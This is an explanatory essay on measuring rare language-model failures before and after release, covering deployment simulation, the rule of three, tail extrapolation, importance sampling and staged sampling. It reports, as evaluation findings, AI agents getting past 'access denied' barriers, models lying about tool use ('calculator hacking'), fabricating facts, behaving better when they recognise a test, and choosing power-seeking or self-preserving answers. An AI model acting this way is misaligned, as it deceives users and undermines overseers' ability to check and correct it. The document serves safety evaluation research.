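OpenAI builds one of its main safety tests from real conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the error rates on this test are not representative of average use. Suppose prompts like those in the test make up a share $h$ of real requests, and the model fails on a share $f_{\text{hard}}$ of them and a share $f_{\text{rest}}$ of all others. Its overall failure rate is

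$$r = h\,f_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\,f_{\text{rest}}$$

The test measures only $f_{\text{hard}}$. A model that fails on 5% of hard prompts will produce 50 such failures per million requests if one request in 1,000 is hard, but only one per two million requests if one in 100,000 is hard.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared results on hard prompts with failure rates in real ChatGPT conversations. The table gives results for two kinds of disallowed content across four successive models.

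| Model | Sexual content, hard prompts | Sexual content, real use (per 100,000 answers) | Hate, hard prompts | Hate, real use (per 100,000 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures involving sexual content became less common on hard prompts but more common in real use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content almost three times as often as GPT-5.4 on hard prompts, but about equally often in real use. One likely reason is that the hard prompts cover situations where older models failed, so they may miss situations where only the new model fails.

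For agents, the two kinds of figure can be far apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, while working on a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had set, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's. Part of the difference arises because the barrier test also counted low-stakes misbehaviour. Astra did better in both tests, but only the simulation gives a rough idea of how often an employee would encounter serious misbehaviour.

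### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. **Sample openings.** Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next answer.
3. **Audit.** An automated process searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet catalogued.
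4. **Estimate rates.** The researchers write grading instructions for each known behaviour and fix them in advance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking in this study, then labels every answer. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

In its March system card, OpenAI forecast that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with the company's harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues measured 63 per 100,000 after release.

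A random sample of real conversations includes every kind of request in proportion to its use, without anyone having to list the kinds first. This is a major advantage for rare inputs, which test designers are likely to overlook. But the estimate is a single failure rate for all requests, so someone has to examine the failures to learn which kinds of request they came from.

Real openings also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This advantage was smaller in the later coding simulation. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came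 from several models. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs.

### What the forecasts got right

The June study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or poor work, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

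The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly before the model's release. They revised these forecasts in April after improving the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Nine kinds of disallowed content also had hard-prompt scores, which allowed 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these, and hard prompts did in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and hard prompts 9 times.

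Three of the six large changes that hard prompts missed were in extremism. Every model's failure rate on the hard extremism prompts was 0.0%, so the test could not show a change. Without extremism, the difference between the methods is much smaller, with simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and hard prompts in 7.

Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method can therefore distinguish common behaviours from rare ones. However, the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were three times too low, so the size of the errors matters too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

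### Where the forecasts failed

A developer could also just assume that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation did not beat this assumption overall. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for each behaviour was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the forecast, $N$ is the number of real answers checked and $K$ is the number that showed the behaviour. Lower is better, and errors on common behaviours usually count for more. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

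| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulation correctly forecast a large rise in lying about tools, but its poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly offset that gain in accuracy. The largest proportional error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Simulation forecast a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

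Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But this split favours simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

Simulation had a smaller advantage over hard prompts in predicting exact rates than in predicting direction. Williams and colleagues used the three earlier models to convert each hard-prompt score into a predicted rate, and simulation was more accurate than these predictions for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). They had corrected a mistake in the conversion after seeing the real rates, so they don't treat the result as confirmed.

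The audit has a short track record. Running it on a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and it was fairly common. Finding it is therefore weak evidence that an audit would catch a rare form.

### Changing requests and imperfect simulation

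A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations as well as on openings from GPT-5.2's. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the simulated rate with GPT-5.2's openings, $r_{\text{own}}$ the simulated rate with GPT-5.4's own openings, and $r_{\text{real}}$ the rate in real use. Then

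$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{real}}}$$

The ratio $r_{\text{old}}/r_{\text{own}}$ measures the effect of a change in what users sent, and $r_{\text{own}}/r_{\text{real}}$ measures the effect of imperfect simulation. For example, if $r_{\text{old}}$, $r_{\text{own}}$ and $r_{\text{real}}$ were 10, 12 and 30, the change in requests would account for a factor of 1.2 and the simulation for a factor of 2.5. One error can also raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so that they partly cancel.

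Imperfect simulation was the main problem for the behaviours with the worst forecasts. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the system that serves users. They have since removed this difference.

Tools are harder to simulate. A web search may return different pages a month later, and a command may depend on files that no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They did this for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and let the model consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.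 A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

Simulation of ordinary chats has also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when the company simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and compared the disallowed content with that in real use. But OpenAI had changed the process too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, so the fifth step was missing for that release.

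The small effect of changing requests makes it easier to predict a model's behaviour from past use. The effect may not stay small under larger changes, because these models came out within months of one another and served the same chat product. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that forecasts would remain accurate if a model gained a major new ability.

### Limits for rare requests

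The sample leaves out some places where unusual requests are likely. It excludes conversations with attached files, temporary chats, business accounts, the coding agent Codex, requests from other companies' software, and users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hospital's questions about an uncommon drug might therefore never appear.

Each simulated answer also follows a conversation that an older model helped to write. By the fortieth turn, the new model might have taken the conversation in a different direction. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments, but those estimates were averages over all conversations, most of which may be short.

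Many ordinary mistakes fall outside the 20 behaviours. An answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is false, so a wrong answer about an obscure illness doesn't count if the reasoning treats it as true. Developers could use the same method to count such errors, but the grader would need the right answer, which it is least likely to have for obscure subjects.

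Even a suitable grader can distort very low rates. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 acceptable answers, a behaviour that actually occurs in 1 in 100,000 answers will look twice as common as it is.

The audit may also miss rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. They set their detection threshold at a true rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 answers, because they calculated that a behaviour with that rate would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 74,000 times a day.

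A failure confined to one kind of request can be common within that kind and still fall below the threshold. If that kind makes up one request in 10,000, the sample contains about 70 examples, and the model must fail on 29% of them to reach the threshold. If that kind makes up one request in 100,000, the failure stays below the threshold even if the model fails every time.

Past conversations don't include uses that emerge later. People don't ask for help with a tool before its release, and they may avoid tasks that the current model does badly. If a better model leads them to try those tasks, their first requests will be unlike those in the sample.

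### A version with public data

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

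Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the accuracy of predictions from public chat data depended heavily on the behaviour. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. But across all the models, prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents, including calculator hacking, as for the rest. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so such data contain few of the long tasks in which agents tend to go wrong.

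Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether both tests reflect a general tendency to behave well or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults. In the second case, a good Petri score would be weak evidence about rare and serious faults.

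### What a test without failures can rule out

Sometimes a test finds no failures, just as a surgeon may not yet have seen a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple formula for such cases, now known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $n$ trials, and $n$ is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

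To derive the rule, suppose that each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, so the test would then need about 470,000 trials.

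In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags on tasks like these could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 for either model.

The upper limit on the failure rate is much weaker for a rare kind of request. If one in 10,000 conversations contains that kind of request, a random sample of 300,000 includes only about 30 examples. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate for that kind could still be about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 examples without a failure, which means randomly sampling about 3 million conversations. A developer who already knows about that kind of request can collect or write 300 examples directly.

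The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the developer needs twice as many trials to reach the same limit. Near-copies of one prompt add little evidence, because the model will probably handle them all the same way. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, a random test would need to cover about 30 million, more than 20 times the number in OpenAI's study.

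## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Random testing is impractical when failures are very rare because, by the rule of three, confirming a very low failure rate can take millions of tests. Researchers can estimate such rates from far fewer tests by extrapolating from near-failures, testing failure-prone prompts more often and correcting for the oversampling, or approaching a failure in stages. All of these methods replace some of the testing with assumptions.

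### Extrapolating from near-failures

Most tests record only whether an answer was acceptable, but models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a good answer once may get a bad one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the probability $p$ that a given prompt produces an unwanted answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of failure and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably both pass a single test, but the first is ten million times more likely to fail.

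They convert each probability into a score that can take any value and rises with $p$:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

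Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test. The highest score among $n$ prompts should be near the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\!\big(-e^{-\psi_n}\big)$$

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that the score rises by 0.5 between the level that one prompt in 100 exceeds and the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. Continuing the line gives:

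| Number of prompts | Highest score | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

To check such forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They usually chose one particular sentence as the unwanted answer, because calculating its probability takes little compute.

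The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

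Small risks can also add up across many prompts. If each prompt $i$ gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a model is given 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts to forecast this chance for up to 500,000, with an average error of about 20-fold. Above 100,000, they had to reuse prompts from the same pool.

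The forecasts were much closer in an experiment without hostile prompts. A model wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how often each one led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was about 15%, but it rose to about 50% when no system prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast matters most.

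### When the tail contains something new

In all these experiments, the small test and the larger set came from the same source. Even then, the small test can miss a kind of request that appears in the larger set. If the model handles that kind badly, the worst scores will lie far above a line fitted to the other scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse examples, the highest risk among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times what the method had forecast from 250 others.

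Their analysis attributes such errors to random noise in the highest scores, a tail that curves instead of following a straight line, and kinds of request missing from the test. Fitting a better curve to the tail might correct the second problem. But if a model's scores on common requests carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common requests can succeed.

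Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model so that the forecast from the test matches the results in the deployment. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The improvement on toxic prompts was smaller, with a median of 3.3-fold for Qwen3-0.6B. The training prompts must also include the rare kinds, so developers still need to find them.

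Estimates from a few extreme points can mislead even when the fit looks good. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how heavy the tail of one model's toxicity scores was, with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 points in the tail, the noise appeared to change the tail's shape by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference the study counted as meaningful. The fit to this sample passed a standard test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Jones and colleagues assume the tail's shape instead of estimating it, which requires less data, but ten points are still very few.

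### Testing failure-prone prompts more often

A tester who suspects where the failures are can test those prompts more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ now be the probability that users send prompt $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the tester picks it. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

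where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts less the more the tester favoured that prompt.

For example, suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 user queries, and a tester draws half of 1,000 test prompts from it. Each failure of this kind gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 25 of the 500 prompts fail, they contribute $25 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or 5 in a million, to the overall failure rate. Random sampling would take about 200,000 prompts to find one such failure.

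The correction is exact on average as long as the tester has some chance of picking every prompt that can fail. In practice, the tester may never find the important ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

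Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations, using very small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and the rare event was that the model predicted one particular token next. They chose events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely, gave the best estimates.

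That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton treated failed searches. When a search finds no input that triggers the event, the estimate is zero, which their measure of error can't handle. They solved this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), used a measure that can handle zeros and found that the searches often failed on the rarest events.

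Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches the event in stages by changing the model's activations instead of its input. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method performed best on two of the three models and tied for best on the other. When they penalised underestimates heavily, an older activation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

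### Rare mistakes in school arithmetic

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to problems that models almost always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy. The study turned nine school mathematics problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. A model counted as failing a version if its most common answer over several attempts was wrong.

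The failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions with one cup of water, where the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons. A single number can therefore cause a rare failure on an otherwise ordinary request.

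The method learns these patterns over ten rounds of sampling. It starts by drawing all values equally often, and after each round it makes the values found in failed versions more likely. The final tests still include some draws from the original mix, so every version has some chance of appearing.

With 16 attempts per version, this method matched the precision of random sampling with 156 times fewer tests on one problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With four attempts, it barely reduced the number of tests needed on the same problem, because random mistakes hid the pattern. In 9 of the 17 combinations of model and problem, the reduction was less than fivefold even with the largest number of attempts.

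The estimates showed differences that an ordinary test would miss. On a problem about fish, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. These figures give every version equal weight. If real users asked about sevenths more often than about halves, gpt-oss-20b would fail more often than its score on the juggling problem suggests.

The same correction works for answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations to make an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from it, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give such answers to the same prompt. This could reduce the computation needed for extrapolation, which requires a failure probability for every prompt.

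### Approaching a failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents RareTrap, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. The probability of the most severe is

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times\cdots\times P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

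Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model's answer reaches 20,000 tokens. The tester sends 200 random prompts and keeps the 20 with the longest answers. The tester then makes small random changes to these 20 prompts to produce a new set of 200, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the shortest of the 20 answers. From the new set, the tester again keeps the 20 prompts with the longest answers and uses them to produce the next set.

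If 60 of the 200 prompts (30%) reach 20,000 tokens after four such stages, the estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 100,000. The estimate takes about 1,000 queries, while random sampling would need about 100,000 to find three cases.

The method needs prompts that it can change slightly, so RareTrap builds each one from 200 random numbers. It converts the numbers into 40 points in the space where a small helper model represents its tokens. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt, and the 40 tokens need not form a sentence.

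In the actual runs, each stage used 1,000 prompts, or stopped after the first 200 if at least 20 had reached the target. The table shows how often answers reached 20,000 tokens for ten open models and two commercial ones.

| Model | Helper: Qwen3-0.6B | Helper: the tested model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% |
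| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.13% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | – |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. This took 3,700 queries; random sampling would have found about one case with the same number. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which shows how much they differed from ordinary requests. With GPT-5.4, nearly all the answers that reached the limit were entirely hidden reasoning, so the user would have seen nothing.

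RareTrap's average estimate agreed with plain random sampling in four settings where the researchers used both. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. Most of the failures in the table are common enough to measure with a few thousand random prompts, so the method has not yet been shown to be accurate for the rarer failures, where it would save the most sampling.

### Whose prompts the probability describes

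The probability of failure depends on both the model and the set of prompts. A model that mishandles questions about one uncommon drug will fail far more often in a specialist clinic that prescribes it than in general use.

RareTrap's results show the same dependence. The estimate for Nemotron Nano 9B was 0.93% with one helper model and 54.5% with another. Estimates also varied with prompt length. With Qwen3-0.6B as the helper, Qwen3-14B reached the limit on 1.0% of prompts built from 20 tokens and 0.09% of those built from 80. The researchers say their figures are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour. A model that rambles when given 40 unrelated tokens may still answer a question in Kazakh well.

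Extrapolation is the easiest method to apply to real use, because it needs only a random sample of requests and a risk score for each. A company could run it on its own logs. The estimate would apply to the worst cases among requests like those in the sample, and the test on toxic prompts suggests it could be much too low.

Importance sampling requires the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular message. Wu and Hilton suggest using a language model to define the distribution of prompts, since it assigns every text a probability. A developer could also sort past requests into categories, test extra examples of the rare ones, and weight the results by each category's share of use. This would give a failure rate for each known category as well as an overall rate. If the mix of requests later changed, the developer could update the weights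 without repeating the tests, as long as the requests within each category stayed similar.

Staged sampling needs a way to alter a realistic prompt slightly while keeping it realistic, and a measure of severity that rises before the failure occurs. Answer length works well because an answer of 8,000 tokens is partway to 20,000. If a model gives the wrong dose for only one drug, there is no such gradual rise, because its answers for other drugs stay correct as the prompts approach the exception.

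No method yet gives a reliable failure rate for kinds of natural requests that the developer has neither logged nor anticipated. These methods also still need a reliable grader, since the studies used events that a program could check or score, such as a specific sentence, a wrong sum or a very long answer.
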